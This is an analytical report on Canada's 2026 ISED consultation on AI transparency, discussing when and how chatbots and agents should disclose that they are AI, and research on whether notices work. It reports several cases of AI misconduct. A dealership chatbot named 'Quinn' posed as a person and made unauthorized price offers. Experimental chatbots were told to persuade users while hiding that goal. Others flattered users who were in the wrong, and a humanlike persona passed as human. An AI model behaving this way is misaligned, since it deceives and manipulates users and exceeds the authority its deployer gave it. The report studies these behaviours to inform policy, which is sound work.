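# Disclosure rules for chatbots and AI agents in Canada's 2026 AI transparency consultation

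## How the consultation came about and how it worked

From July 23 to September 23, 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and technology policy, consulted the public on how to make artificial intelligence more transparent. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, announced the consultation, and the Government of Canada (2026) invited answers from Canadians and residents of Canada, businesses, researchers, civil society organizations, and First Nations, Inuit and Métis groups. ISED's discussion paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), set out the issues and the questions.

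The paper defines transparency broadly, as the availability of information about when someone is using an AI system, how it works, and what it can and cannot do. How much information is enough depends on who needs it. A customer using a support chat may only want to know whether they are talking to a person. A worker whose performance is scored by a program may want to know what the program measures and how to contest the result, while a company that buys an AI product needs technical documentation. ISED treats these as separate needs that call for different notices and records. The department does not expect more transparency to address every risk from AI, but thinks it can help people make decisions and show where the government should intervene further.

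The paper contains no draft law. ISED writes that the government has committed to working on transparency but has not decided the outcome in advance, and that the responses will inform whether and how it acts. The measures in the paper are therefore options on which ISED wanted opinions.

### The path to the consultation

Canada had already tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger bill, C-27, from Justin Trudeau's Liberal government. The bill lapsed when prorogation ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) recounts, the Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, and some months later the new government announced a task force and a 30-day "national sprint" to prepare an AI strategy.

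The sprint ran through October 2025. ISED received more than 11,300 responses and 32 reports from the 28 members of the task force. The official summary, quoted in Teresa Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes it as the largest public consultation in the department's history. Scassa lists the short timelines among the reasons it was controversial. ISED used four large language models on the responses, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

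On its results page, under safe AI and public trust, ISED lists respondents' call to "require transparency, strong oversight and risk-based certification". Respondents were not a representative sample of Canadians. By the department's breakdown, 35% came from information technology and cybersecurity, 20% from professional, scientific and technical services, and 10% from health care. They were also self-selected, having felt strongly enough to answer within a 30-day window. The results are good evidence that organized and technically minded Canadians wanted disclosure rules, but weaker evidence of what other Canadians wanted.

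Carney launched the resulting strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. Most of it concerns the economy. Its targets are 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Protecting the public is the first of its six pillars, largely for the practical reason that people will not take up a technology they distrust. The full text, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. When Solomon opened the consultation, he said, "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust." The government wants five times as many firms to use AI and sees public trust as necessary for that. This helps explain why the discussion paper raises concerns about both the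 burden of notices on businesses and customers who mistake a machine for a person.

The consultation grew out of one line in the strategy, which promises that Canada "will work on AI transparency", including tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content, so that people can better understand when they are interacting with AI systems. That wording covers chatbots but does not mention AI agents, although the passage before it refers to their growing adoption and another part of the strategy promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents". ISED first gave agents their own chapter in the discussion paper seven weeks later. BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?* reported that some critics had found the strategy sparse on detail and toothless on privacy and safety.

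Two related bills were already before Parliament when the consultation opened. Eli Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Bill C-36 would reform privacy law. ISED was in effect asking what Canada needs beyond these bills.

### The five areas and the terms they use

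The discussion paper divides transparency into five areas:

- AI-Generated Content: how to detect and identify text, images, audio and video that an AI system made.
- AI Interaction: how people can know that they are interacting with an AI system.
- Information about AI Systems: what developers and others should publish about how a system was built, what it can do and where it fails.
- AI Incidents: how to track serious failures and harms.
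- AI Agents: how to follow what agents do, including what they do with one another.

Two of the consultation's topics, AI Interaction and AI Agents, concern people's dealings with machines. On interaction, ISED asked when it matters most that people know they are dealing with AI, when it does not matter, what makes a disclosure meaningful, and who should be responsible for it. On agents, it asked in which contexts people most need to know that one is in use, who should disclose this, what records those responsible should keep, and to whom they should make disclosures. It also asked what businesses need to know before they can use agents with confidence. For both topics, ISED's last question was whether existing practices and laws are enough.

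A chatbot is an AI system that converses with a person in text or speech, such as the assistant on a shop's website that answers questions about deliveries. Some chatbots are companions, designed for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship, which people use, for example, to feel less lonely. An AI agent takes actions for someone. Amazon's Alexa for shopping, one of the examples in the discussion paper, can put items in a cart and complete the purchase. The two categories overlap because companies have been adding the ability to act to chatbots that people already use. A customer-service bot that chats with a buyer and then issues a refund is both, so a rule written for one category could easily cover products that the government meant to address under the other.

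ISED also defined the parties involved in a disclosure. Developers build AI models and systems. Deployers are organizations that put AI into the products, services or processes they offer or operate, and users are the people and organizations that ultimately use the result. Suppose a hotel builds a booking assistant on a language model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere is the developer, the hotel is the deployer, and the guest is the user. One company is often both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, builds its own models and also offers ChatGPT. ISED points out that when several organizations are involved, each may know little about what the others have done or what safeguards they applied, so responsibility is hard to assign to any one of them.

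These definitions fit agents less well than chatbots. When a homeowner's agent asks a plumber for a quote, the plumber is dealing with AI but is not its developer, deployer or user. The same is true of a job applicant whose file an employer's AI system screens. The paper discusses people in the applicant's position, but none of its three categories covers them.

To show how fast AI is spreading, ISED relies on a Statistics Canada survey from the second quarter of 2026, in which 19.2% of businesses reported having used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous 12 months. That was up from 12.2% a year earlier and triple the share in 2024. It was also more than businesses had planned. The strategy, published only weeks before the consultation, still cited an earlier finding that 14.5% intended to use AI by mid-2026. The survey doesn't measure how many people have talked to a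 chatbot or agent, because it counts a factory that inspects parts with AI the same as a bank that uses AI to answer its customers.

### How people could answer, and what they could ask for

People could take part by filling in an anonymous online survey or emailing written comments, according to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reported that Solomon repeated the invitation in an online post at the end of July, saying he wanted to hear what meaningful and practical transparency might look like.

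ISED told participants that it would consider submissions public documents and might post them online, and that they should leave out personal or confidential information. It added that it might use AI tools to process the feedback, depending on the volume. The confidentiality rule probably matters more for agents than for chatbots. Anyone can see whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, but how a company logs its agents' actions and how often those agents go wrong is mostly internal knowledge. Companies could include this information in their submissions only if they were willing to make it public.

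For each of the five areas, the last question offered the same menu of possible government action, with six kinds of measure on it:

| Instrument | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Legislation and regulation | Creates binding obligations |
| Guidance and codes of conduct | Set expectations that firms adopt voluntarily |
| Standards and technical solutions | Give firms and auditors a common yardstick, or build disclosure into the technology |
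| Research and development | Produces evidence and better tools |
| Literacy programs | Teach people to recognize AI and judge what it tells them |
| Procurement requirements | Make disclosure a condition of selling to government |

Canada already uses several of these. It has had a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems (the Code) since 2023, the Standards Council of Canada accredits bodies that certify companies against AI standards, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds and carries out research. ISED expects effective policy to combine instruments according to the risk and the setting, and does not rank them. The instruments differ in whom they reach. A procurement rule applies only to firms that want government contracts. A literacy program places no requirements on the company that runs a chatbot and leaves customers to work out for themselves whether they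 are dealing with one.

Four further questions applied to all five areas. In the first, ISED asked where transparency matters most and where action would be premature. Agents are the obvious candidate for waiting, since the department describes their deployment as "nascent" and leaves open whether government action would add anything to what industry and standards bodies are already doing. The argument for acting now is that practices become fixed early, and that it is cheaper to design an activity log into a product than to add one later.

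Another question was how any measure should account for small and medium-sized firms. This matters in Canada because, according to the strategy, micro, small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99 percent of businesses and employ 14.3 million people. Exempting all of them would leave very few deployers under the rule. But without any allowance, the duty would fall on shops that bought their chatbot from a supplier and cannot change how it works.

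ISED also asked how to keep federal measures coherent with those of provinces, territories and other countries, and which foreign approaches Canada could best learn from. Some provinces have started to regulate particular uses of AI, and the companies that build the most widely used chatbots are already subject to rules abroad. Finally, ISED asked how to design measures that will still work as the technology changes. This is difficult because the chatbots the paper covers mainly answered questions a few years ago and now also book, buy and send messages.

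### Where the process stands

The consultation closed on September 23, 2026. ISED has promised to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report, but its consultation page gives no publication date. By early December 2026, the government had published neither the report nor a statement of what it plans to do about chatbots or agents as a result of the consultation.

The wait is in line with the department's recent practice. It closed the strategy consultation at the end of October 2025, released the findings about three months later, in February 2026, and published the strategy four months after that. At the same pace, the department would release a report on the transparency consultation around the end of December 2026, and any policy decision would come well into 2027.

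Until then, only the answers that respondents have published themselves are available. The law professor Michael Geist posted his submission in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026) on September 23, and CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) summarized the Canadian Bar Association's recommendations a month later. Such submissions come from people and organizations with a professional interest in AI policy. The public's responses to the anonymous survey will not be known until ISED reports on them.

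## When a person should be told that they are dealing with AI

ISED asked four questions under "AI Interaction". The first was when and why it matters most to know that you are interacting with AI, and whether there are situations in which you don't need to know. The other three, on what makes a disclosure meaningful, who should be responsible for it and whether current practices and laws are enough, depend on the answer, because nobody can word a disclosure or decide who must give it without knowing which situations call for one. ISED gives examples of situations where disclosure matters less and where it matters more. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a video almost certainly knows that they are using AI, and many companies use AI in back-office processes that have little effect on anyone outside the company. But a customer who writes to an unlabelled support chat may well believe that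 an employee is answering.

### Three kinds of contact with AI

The most familiar kind of contact is a conversation, in which an AI system writes or speaks to a person who may not know it is a machine. Knowing can change how the person handles the exchange. A customer might check a refund policy elsewhere before relying on the answer, or ask for an employee. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain notice rules that took effect in the European Union on August 2, give much the same purpose for notice, which is to let people adjust how far they trust the system and avoid relying on it too much.

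An organization can also use AI to help make a decision about someone who never interacts with the system, as when an employer assesses a job application or an insurer processes a claim. Even without a conversation in which they could be misled, these people may want to know that AI influenced the result so that they can correct wrong information or ask a person to review the decision. A chatbot's first message can disclose that it is AI, but a screening program doesn't exchange messages with applicants, so the employer has to tell them some other way. ISED mentions a consent form as one option for people whom an AI system will evaluate.

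In the remaining kind of contact, AI selects what someone sees online, such as the videos in a feed. ISED notes that people disagree about whether this is an interaction. One argument that it is one is that the feed responds to its user, so a person who watches two videos about back pain soon gets more of them. ISED adds that people who know an algorithm is choosing for them may behave differently as consumers. On the other side, nobody addresses a feed or mistakes it for a human, and so many shops, search pages and social networks rank what they show that a notice would appear almost everywhere.

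The European Commission took the narrower view. It applies its chatbot rule only to systems that deal with a person directly, in a two-way exchange of information or actions with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". The Commission excludes recommendation algorithms, though this is open to some argument because a feed that adapts to every click is responsive in the ordinary sense. The exclusion matters less than it would otherwise, because online platforms in the EU have a separate duty to explain the main factors behind their rankings. That explanation is more useful to someone scrolling through a feed than a label reading "AI". If Canada left recommendation algorithms out of a chatbot rule, it would need a similar separate rule to cover them.

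### What should trigger a notice

A disclosure trigger is the condition under which an organization must give a notice. ISED describes three views of what the trigger should be. Some people would require a notice when a system could be mistaken for a human, others would require one when the stakes are high, and others would let each sector have its own rule.

Requiring disclosure when an AI could be mistaken for a human targets deception. A person who thinks they are talking to an employee is likely to assume that the employee understands the problem and has some authority to solve it. If they are talking to a chatbot, both assumptions may be false. This requirement would not apply to the many AI tools that nobody would confuse with a person.

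Many chatbots can now pass for human. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, in which the researchers had expected the language and culture to give the model away. Judges in the 36 games got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and could not decide in the other three. These people knew they might be talking to a machine and were trying to catch it, so an ordinary customer would probably do no better.

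A chatbot's design also affects whether people take it for a human. Participants in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked GPT-4o, a baseline, as the human only 21% of the time. A regulator would therefore have to look at both the underlying model and how the deployer sets up the chatbot, including whether it has a human name or a photograph of a person.

If the government read "could be mistaken" broadly, the disclosure rule would apply to nearly every chatbot, including those whose users already know they are using AI. The EU rule exempts obvious cases, which the European Commission limits to those where there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with AI. The exemption covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot.

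The trigger also does not cover the job applicant, who never interacts with the system, and it does not clearly cover AI that alters a human speaker's voice. Global News reported that Roch LeBlanc of the union Unifor told a parliamentary committee on April 30 that at least one of Canada's three big telecom companies, which he did not name, was using AI to mask the accents of offshore call-centre workers. Rogers and Bell denied doing so, and Telus, whose subsidiary TELUS Digital had announced a partnership to "soften accents", did not respond. Renee Sieber, a McGill University professor, called the practice "a kind of deception". In Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, TELUS Digital defended the technology as support for communication between humans. Because the caller does reach a human, a rule about machines that pass for people would not apply, even if the caller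 feels misled about who is on the line.

A high-stakes rule would require notice when a person has a lot to lose. ISED's examples are financial, health and employment matters. The main advantages are that companies would focus their effort where a mistake would do the most damage, and that job applicants would be covered. Voluntary notices also seem less likely in some of these settings. ISED observes that deployers may avoid disclosing AI use where this could draw public criticism, such as where people expect more privacy. Health care is a likely example.

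But someone has to decide in advance which stakes count as high, and conversations change subject. A chat about a delivery date becomes a financial matter when the customer asks for a refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how ordinary such an exchange can look. Jake Moffatt was researching flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024), so a $1,000 threshold would have excluded the case.

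A stakes test can also cover too much. A bank's fraud-detection system may check every card payment, and whether it blocks one can matter a good deal, but a notice at each purchase would give customers nothing to act on. The test can also miss someone who spends an evening confiding in what they take to be a new friend. That person may lose no money and come to no harm, but still have good reason to object when they find out it was software.

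People who know an industry can write a disclosure rule for that sector and fit the notice to its procedures. Ontario, for example, requires provincially regulated employers to disclose when they use AI to screen, assess or select job applicants. Such a rule is easier to apply than a general test of deception or stakes because everyone involved knows what hiring is and roughly when an applicant needs the information. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) took the consultation as a sign that similar federal duties were coming, although ISED had not committed to any.

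Sector rules leave gaps between sectors and between provinces. A general-purpose chatbot may answer questions about both a rash and a mortgage, and a companion chatbot does not belong to any traditional industry. A broad rule can also cover trivial uses. In hiring, a program that only removes duplicate applications might count as screening, depending on how the regulator interprets that word.

### The costs of notifying too often

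ISED is cautious about requiring a notice for every use of AI because of the burden on businesses and the effect on the people who read the notices. Without these drawbacks, the government could avoid choosing which uses trigger a notice.

Finding out where a notice is needed can cost a company much more than writing one, because it has to know which of its programs use AI, ask suppliers about the rest and check again when they release an update. In Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), editor Todd Phillips expects AI to reach dealerships mostly as new features in software they already use for pricing, accounting and service appointments, often without a prominent AI label. Under a rule that covered every use, a dealer would have to track all of these features, including ones that make no difference to customers.

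Disclosure fatigue occurs when people see so many notices that they stop paying attention to them, so unnecessary notices can make useful ones less effective. Suppose the same AI label appears on a filtered inbox, a list of recommended shoes and a chat about a loan. The first two labels give the reader no reason to act differently, so after some weeks the reader stops looking at the label and misses it on the loan chat, where it would have been useful. ISED provides no measurements of this effect for chatbots, but it describes a related problem with image labels. Meta's early system labelled pictures as AI-generated after minor retouching. Critics complained that the label was too broad to be meaningful, and Meta changed how it applied the policy.

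ISED warns that once labels on AI-generated content are common, people may assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. The same could happen with chatbots. If most of them disclosed that they were AI, customers would have more reason to believe that an unlabelled chat came from a person. A chatbot that the rule didn't cover, or whose operator ignored it, would then be more convincing. This is an argument for applying the rule broadly to chatbots, even if other uses of AI go unlabelled.

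For many chatbots, a rule can work without requiring repeated notices throughout each conversation. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" and thinks a single prominent notice before the first interaction will be enough in most cases. It expects periodic reminders in riskier cases, such as chatbots that talk to children, give health or financial advice, or act as companions. The Canadian Bar Association also recommends disclosure proportionate to risk rather than a label on every use of AI.

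### The Quinn case

ISED's example of a missing notice is the case of Zack Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the Toronto dealership where he had bought it. The car needed major repairs. In May 2026 he sent an inquiry through the website and was soon texting with "Quinn", an AI system that offered him $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. According to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*, the sales manager later explained that the system had wrongly used the loan balance as the price the dealership should pay.

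Giacomelli asked for more. According to ISED, he countered with $28,500 and Quinn told him the dealership would consider it. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* puts the figure at $28,000 and the reply at "sounds reasonable". Quinn then set up a meeting for 3:30 that day to complete the sale, but a sales consultant phoned beforehand to revoke the offer. He explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made the offer in error, and that the dealership would pay at most $20,000. Nothing in the messages had indicated that Quinn was a chatbot. Giacomelli took the story to CBC News, and the dealership honoured its original offer of $27,162.79 after CBC reporters contacted it.

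A notice in the first message would at least have corrected Giacomelli's impression that Quinn was a person. "I felt this Quinn person was finally hearing me out," he told CBC. He could then have asked an employee to confirm the price before counting on the money, but it is less certain that he would have. The offer was precise to the cent and came with an appointment, and a notice saying only that Quinn was an AI would not have shown that it had no authority to set prices.

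Telling the customer that they were dealing with AI would not have stopped the chatbot from confusing the loan balance with the price. According to Canadian Auto Dealer, the immediate failure was that the dealership let an AI system make a firm offer without an adequate human check. Besides disclosure to customers, Phillips recommends limits on what a chatbot may agree to, approval thresholds and a procedure for passing cases to staff.

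It also would not clearly have changed whether the dealership had to pay. In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, UCDA, the association of Ontario used-car dealers, argued that there was no enforceable contract because Giacomelli's counteroffer rejected the first offer, which the salesperson then withdrew. The withdrawal would have had the same effect if a human had made the offer. UCDA adds that Ontario law requires a written and signed contract, and that a chatbot is not registered to sell cars, as a human salesperson must be. The association speaks for dealers, and its account leaves out Quinn's reply to the counteroffer. If that reply, "sounds reasonable", amounted to an acceptance, the argument about the rejected offer would be weaker, but there would still be no signed contract.

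The Autopian reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that a company cannot hand an employee's job to software and then disown what the software tells customers. It cited the Air Canada decision, in which the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. That case is only partly comparable, because Moffatt had already booked a flight relying on the wrong advice, while Giacomelli still had his car. Neither side's argument depends on whether Quinn disclosed that it was an AI. A clear notice might even have helped the dealership by making it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the price.

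According to Carscoops, the dealership has since allowed only human employees to present buyback offers, which deals with the pricing error, and it now tells customers when they are interacting with AI.

### Six cases compared

ISED does not apply its triggers case by case, so the author applied them to reach the verdicts in the table. The last column counts only sector rules that ISED describes as in force in Canada.

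| Case | Could be mistaken for a human? | High stakes? | Sector rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, the dealership's chatbot | Yes: it had a human name and wrote like an employee | Yes: a sale worth about $27,000 | No |
| Companion chatbot | Usually not at sign-up, if the app is sold as AI; less clear if it claims to be a person | Yes, if emotional dependence counts as a health matter | No |
| Live translation on a phone call | No: the other party is human, even if the voice is artificial | Depends on the call | No |
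| Human agent reading out AI-drafted replies | No: the customer is talking to a person | Depends on the subject | No |
| AI screening of job applicants | No: the applicant never meets it | Yes | Yes, in Ontario |
| Spam filter | No | Rarely | No |

Quinn is the easy case, because either general test would require a notice. Companion chatbots are harder. Most people who download one know that it is software, so they learn little from a notice on the first day. But after months of daily conversation, a lonely user may have come to depend on it, which is why the European Commission names companions among the systems likely to need periodic reminders. A stakes test supports such reminders only if the government counts emotional harm as well as harm to health or finances.

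With live translation, both speakers know they are talking to a person, but they may not know that a program could have got the words wrong. An error matters more when a doctor is explaining a dose than when someone is booking a table. The tool's supplier cannot tell beforehand which kind of call it will be. Under a test based on what is at stake, it would have to show the notice on every call or leave the decision to the hospital or restaurant using the tool.

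In the call-centre example, the need for disclosure depends on how much the human agent contributes. The European Commission exempts customer-service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, but warns companies not to avoid the duty merely because a person could have stepped in. AI-written answers are exempt from the notice only if a human has properly reviewed and sent them. An agent who corrects a draft before reading it out meets that condition, but one who has to read whatever appears on the screen, with no time to check it, is closer to relaying a chatbot's answers, and a customer could reasonably want to know.

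Spam filters ordinarily meet none of the conditions, although they can occasionally hide a job offer. They are among the oldest uses of AI that ISED mentions, and a rule covering every use of AI would require a notice for them.

The government could combine the two general tests and require a notice when a system might pass for a human or when the stakes are high. That would cover Quinn, companion chatbots and the screening of applicants, but not spam filters. Translation and AI-drafted replies would need a notice only on serious matters. Accent-altering software on a routine call about a phone bill would still not need one, because the speaker is human and the customer has little to lose.

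## What a notice should say and whether notices work

ISED asked what makes a disclosure "meaningful and effective for the user" but did not define either word. On a reasonable reading, a notice is meaningful if it tells people something they can use, and effective if they register it and act on it.

### Wording, timing and medium

ISED finds that companies that run chatbots usually give customers some sign that they are dealing with AI, though sometimes only through the system's name. Some call the system "AI-powered", while others use softer terms such as "virtual assistant" or "built-in intelligence". ISED objects that people learn little from the softer terms about whether they are dealing with AI or what the system is authorized to do. "Virtual assistant" is especially unhelpful because it is also a job title for people who do office work remotely. Experimenters have mostly varied whether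 a notice appears, rather than its wording, so the case for using the word "AI" rests more on its ordinary meaning than on experimental evidence.

A company can give the notice at the start, on request or repeatedly. A notice at the start reaches everyone before they rely on an answer. A notice on request reaches only people who already suspect they are talking to a machine, and they may not suspect this for some time. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realize that "Daniel", a caller trying to discuss a property sale, was not a person. Repeated notices suit long conversations that change subject, but they add to disclosure fatigue.

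ISED lists text or audio at the start of an interaction, an explanatory video and a consent form among the possible forms of notice. Text can stay on the screen. A spoken notice has to be short, and a caller who misses it needs a way to hear it again. A video could show how an insurer's system assesses a claim, but someone who has just lost a bank card will not sit through one. A consent form records that an employer told a job applicant about the AI, but consent means little if the applicant's only alternative is to withdraw.

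### Two notices for the same bank chatbot

A blanket statement that AI is present may not be enough, ISED suggests, if people do not know how the interaction affects them. A fuller notice might cover the system's role, what it is designed to do, whether and how it uses personal information, and what human oversight exists. For a bank's support chatbot, a bare notice could read:

> You are chatting with an AI system.

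A fuller one could read:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a bank employee. It can explain accounts and fees and block a lost card. It cannot approve loans or waive fees, and a rate it quotes is not final until an employee confirms it. It may recommend our own products. It can see your balance and your last 90 days of transactions. Employees check a sample of chats each week. You can type "person" to reach an employee now.

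Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot for a fee refund and also asks about mortgage rates. The bare notice tells them that no employee is answering. They can check the chatbot's answers against the bank's website or phone a branch, but they have to find the phone number themselves and guess whether the quoted rate binds the bank.

A customer who reads the fuller notice knows the chatbot can't grant a refund, so they can skip it for that request. They can also treat the mortgage rate as provisional and be a little sceptical when the chatbot suggests the bank's own savings account. Giacomelli, the BMW owner, would have benefited from a similar line about prices.

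The oversight line is the weakest because customers can't act on knowing that employees check a sample of chats. The instruction to type "person", by contrast, gives them a way out of a bad conversation.

The fuller notice also has drawbacks. At 75 words rather than seven, it would fill much of a phone screen. The bank could show the first sentence, the limits and how to reach an employee, and put the rest behind a link. It would also have to rewrite the notice whenever an update changed what the chatbot could do. The line about rates protects the bank as well as the customer, since it gives the bank grounds to refuse to honour a rate its own system quoted.

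Some companies may want to explain in the notice why they use AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment with an AI phone agent that arranges appointments for a large technology company. The agent gives its name and the purpose of the call, and in one of two versions it adds a sentence justifying the use of AI. The experiment tests whether that sentence makes people accept the agent more readily, which matters to the company. A sentence about what the agent can and cannot do would probably be more useful to customers.

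### Whether people notice

People notice a clear disclosure when researchers show them one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a chatbot in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's notice rule took effect. One group first saw a card explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, then a banner above and below the messages throughout the conversation. Afterwards, 97.8% of that group recalled the label.

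That figure should be discounted somewhat. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% also reported remembering one, so some of the correct answers were probably inferred rather than remembered. The chatbot was easy to recognize, and 98–99% of participants in every group knew what they had been talking to. The researchers also kept people on the card's page for at least ten seconds, a wait no company would impose on its customers.

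Most people also reported seeing much less conspicuous notices. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), people ordered from a pizza-delivery chatbot that in some versions introduced itself with "I am a chatbot". Across three experiments, between 95% and 98.6% of those given a notice reported seeing one. But the researchers asked directly whether participants had seen a clear disclosure, which is easier than recalling one unprompted, and excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed.

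Placement matters too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) concludes that where a label is placed affects where people direct their attention. Participants in that experiment saw labels alongside pictures of faces, each shown for four seconds. Chatbot users have longer to look at a notice, but they are there to get something done.

### Trust and sales

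The best-known result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment by the marketing professor Xueming Luo and colleagues. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed what they were before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were curt with chatbots that did this and thought them less knowledgeable and empathetic. The loss was smaller when disclosure came late or when the customer had experience with AI.

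A more recent field experiment found a much smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Luo's team counted purchases and Xu's counted responses. The drivers also had a reason to stay on the line, since the caller might have work for them. Customers who contact a company for help similarly want something from the conversation.

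In De Cicco and colleagues' first experiment, 160 Europeans with an average age of 22 rated their trust in a company that used a chatbot to take pizza orders. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.26 when the chatbot said nothing about itself and 4.81 when it introduced itself as a chatbot. It took the order equally well in both versions. Participants' stated intention to buy hardly differed (5.17 against 5.06), although the researchers' analysis linked lower trust to a lower intention to buy.

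The study's third experiment, with 214 people, compared giving the notice before the chat with giving it during the chat. Trust was 5.26 without a notice, 5.25 when a page before the chat announced a chatbot "supported by artificial intelligence", and 3.82 when the disclosure came during the chat. The drop occurred among people who scored high on a scale measuring the belief that humans are superior to machines.

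The notices differed in wording as well as timing, so the results don't show that a company can avoid losing trust just by putting the notice first. During the chat, the bot called itself "a programmed textbot" and later thanked people for ordering with "the chatbot Pizzabot", and some of the fall in trust may be a reaction to those phrases. The researchers also compare the page before the chat to the cookie notices that people accept automatically. If they are right, the early notice may have left trust unharmed partly because people gave it little thought, even though 95.8% reported seeing it.

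A chatbot's conversational style can cancel the effect of a notice. In the second pizza experiment, with 231 people, disclosure lowered trust from 5.35 to 4.23 when the chatbot wrote plainly, but made no significant difference when it used emojis, animated images and a warmer tone. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, in phone calls, interjections and filler words improved drivers' responses even when the chatbot had disclosed what it was. A company could therefore comply with a notice rule while designing the rest of the conversation to make the notice matter less, and a regulator that checked only the text of the notice would miss this.

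People also lose trust in other people who admit to using AI. Oliver Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma*, according to the business publication Verdict. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, and that clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI. The effect persisted among people who knew AI well and used it often. These cases are closer to the call-centre employee who reads out AI-drafted replies than to a chatbot. Unlike a client who expects a designer's own work, a shopper who asks about delivery times mostly wants the right answer.

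### Whether a notice makes AI less persuasive

Knowing that a message comes from AI seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed a chatbot to use facts and evidence to persuade participants to support one of 60 policy positions, without revealing this goal. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Support rose by 12.6 points in the group without an AI label and by 13.1 points in the group with one.

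A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's purpose. Their card explained that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

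The label may have failed because participants already knew they were talking to AI, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) suggests that this is not the full explanation. Researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, told that a human policy expert wrote it, or told nothing about its author. Of those given an author, 94.6% believed what they were told. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who believed that a human expert wrote the message were not detectably easier to persuade, so the persuasion apparently came from the arguments.

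But more detail does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

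Two longer banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this can harm relationships and well-being. People who saw these banners trusted the chatbot somewhat less and thought it less objective. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment could not rule out small effects. Still, people may feel better protected than they are if a warning lowers their trust without changing their judgment.

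The two fuller notices may have had different effects because one was more specific. The political card named the exact opinion the chatbot would push, so readers knew which claims to question. The flattery banner described something that "may" happen, and a person who feels wronged can easily assume that this time the chatbot agrees because they are right. The subjects also differed, and praise for one's own conduct is probably harder to discount than an argument about tax. A bank notice saying "this assistant earns us money when you add insurance" would be closer to the political card, while "AI can make mistakes" would be closer to the flattery banner.

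### Reminders for users of companion chatbots

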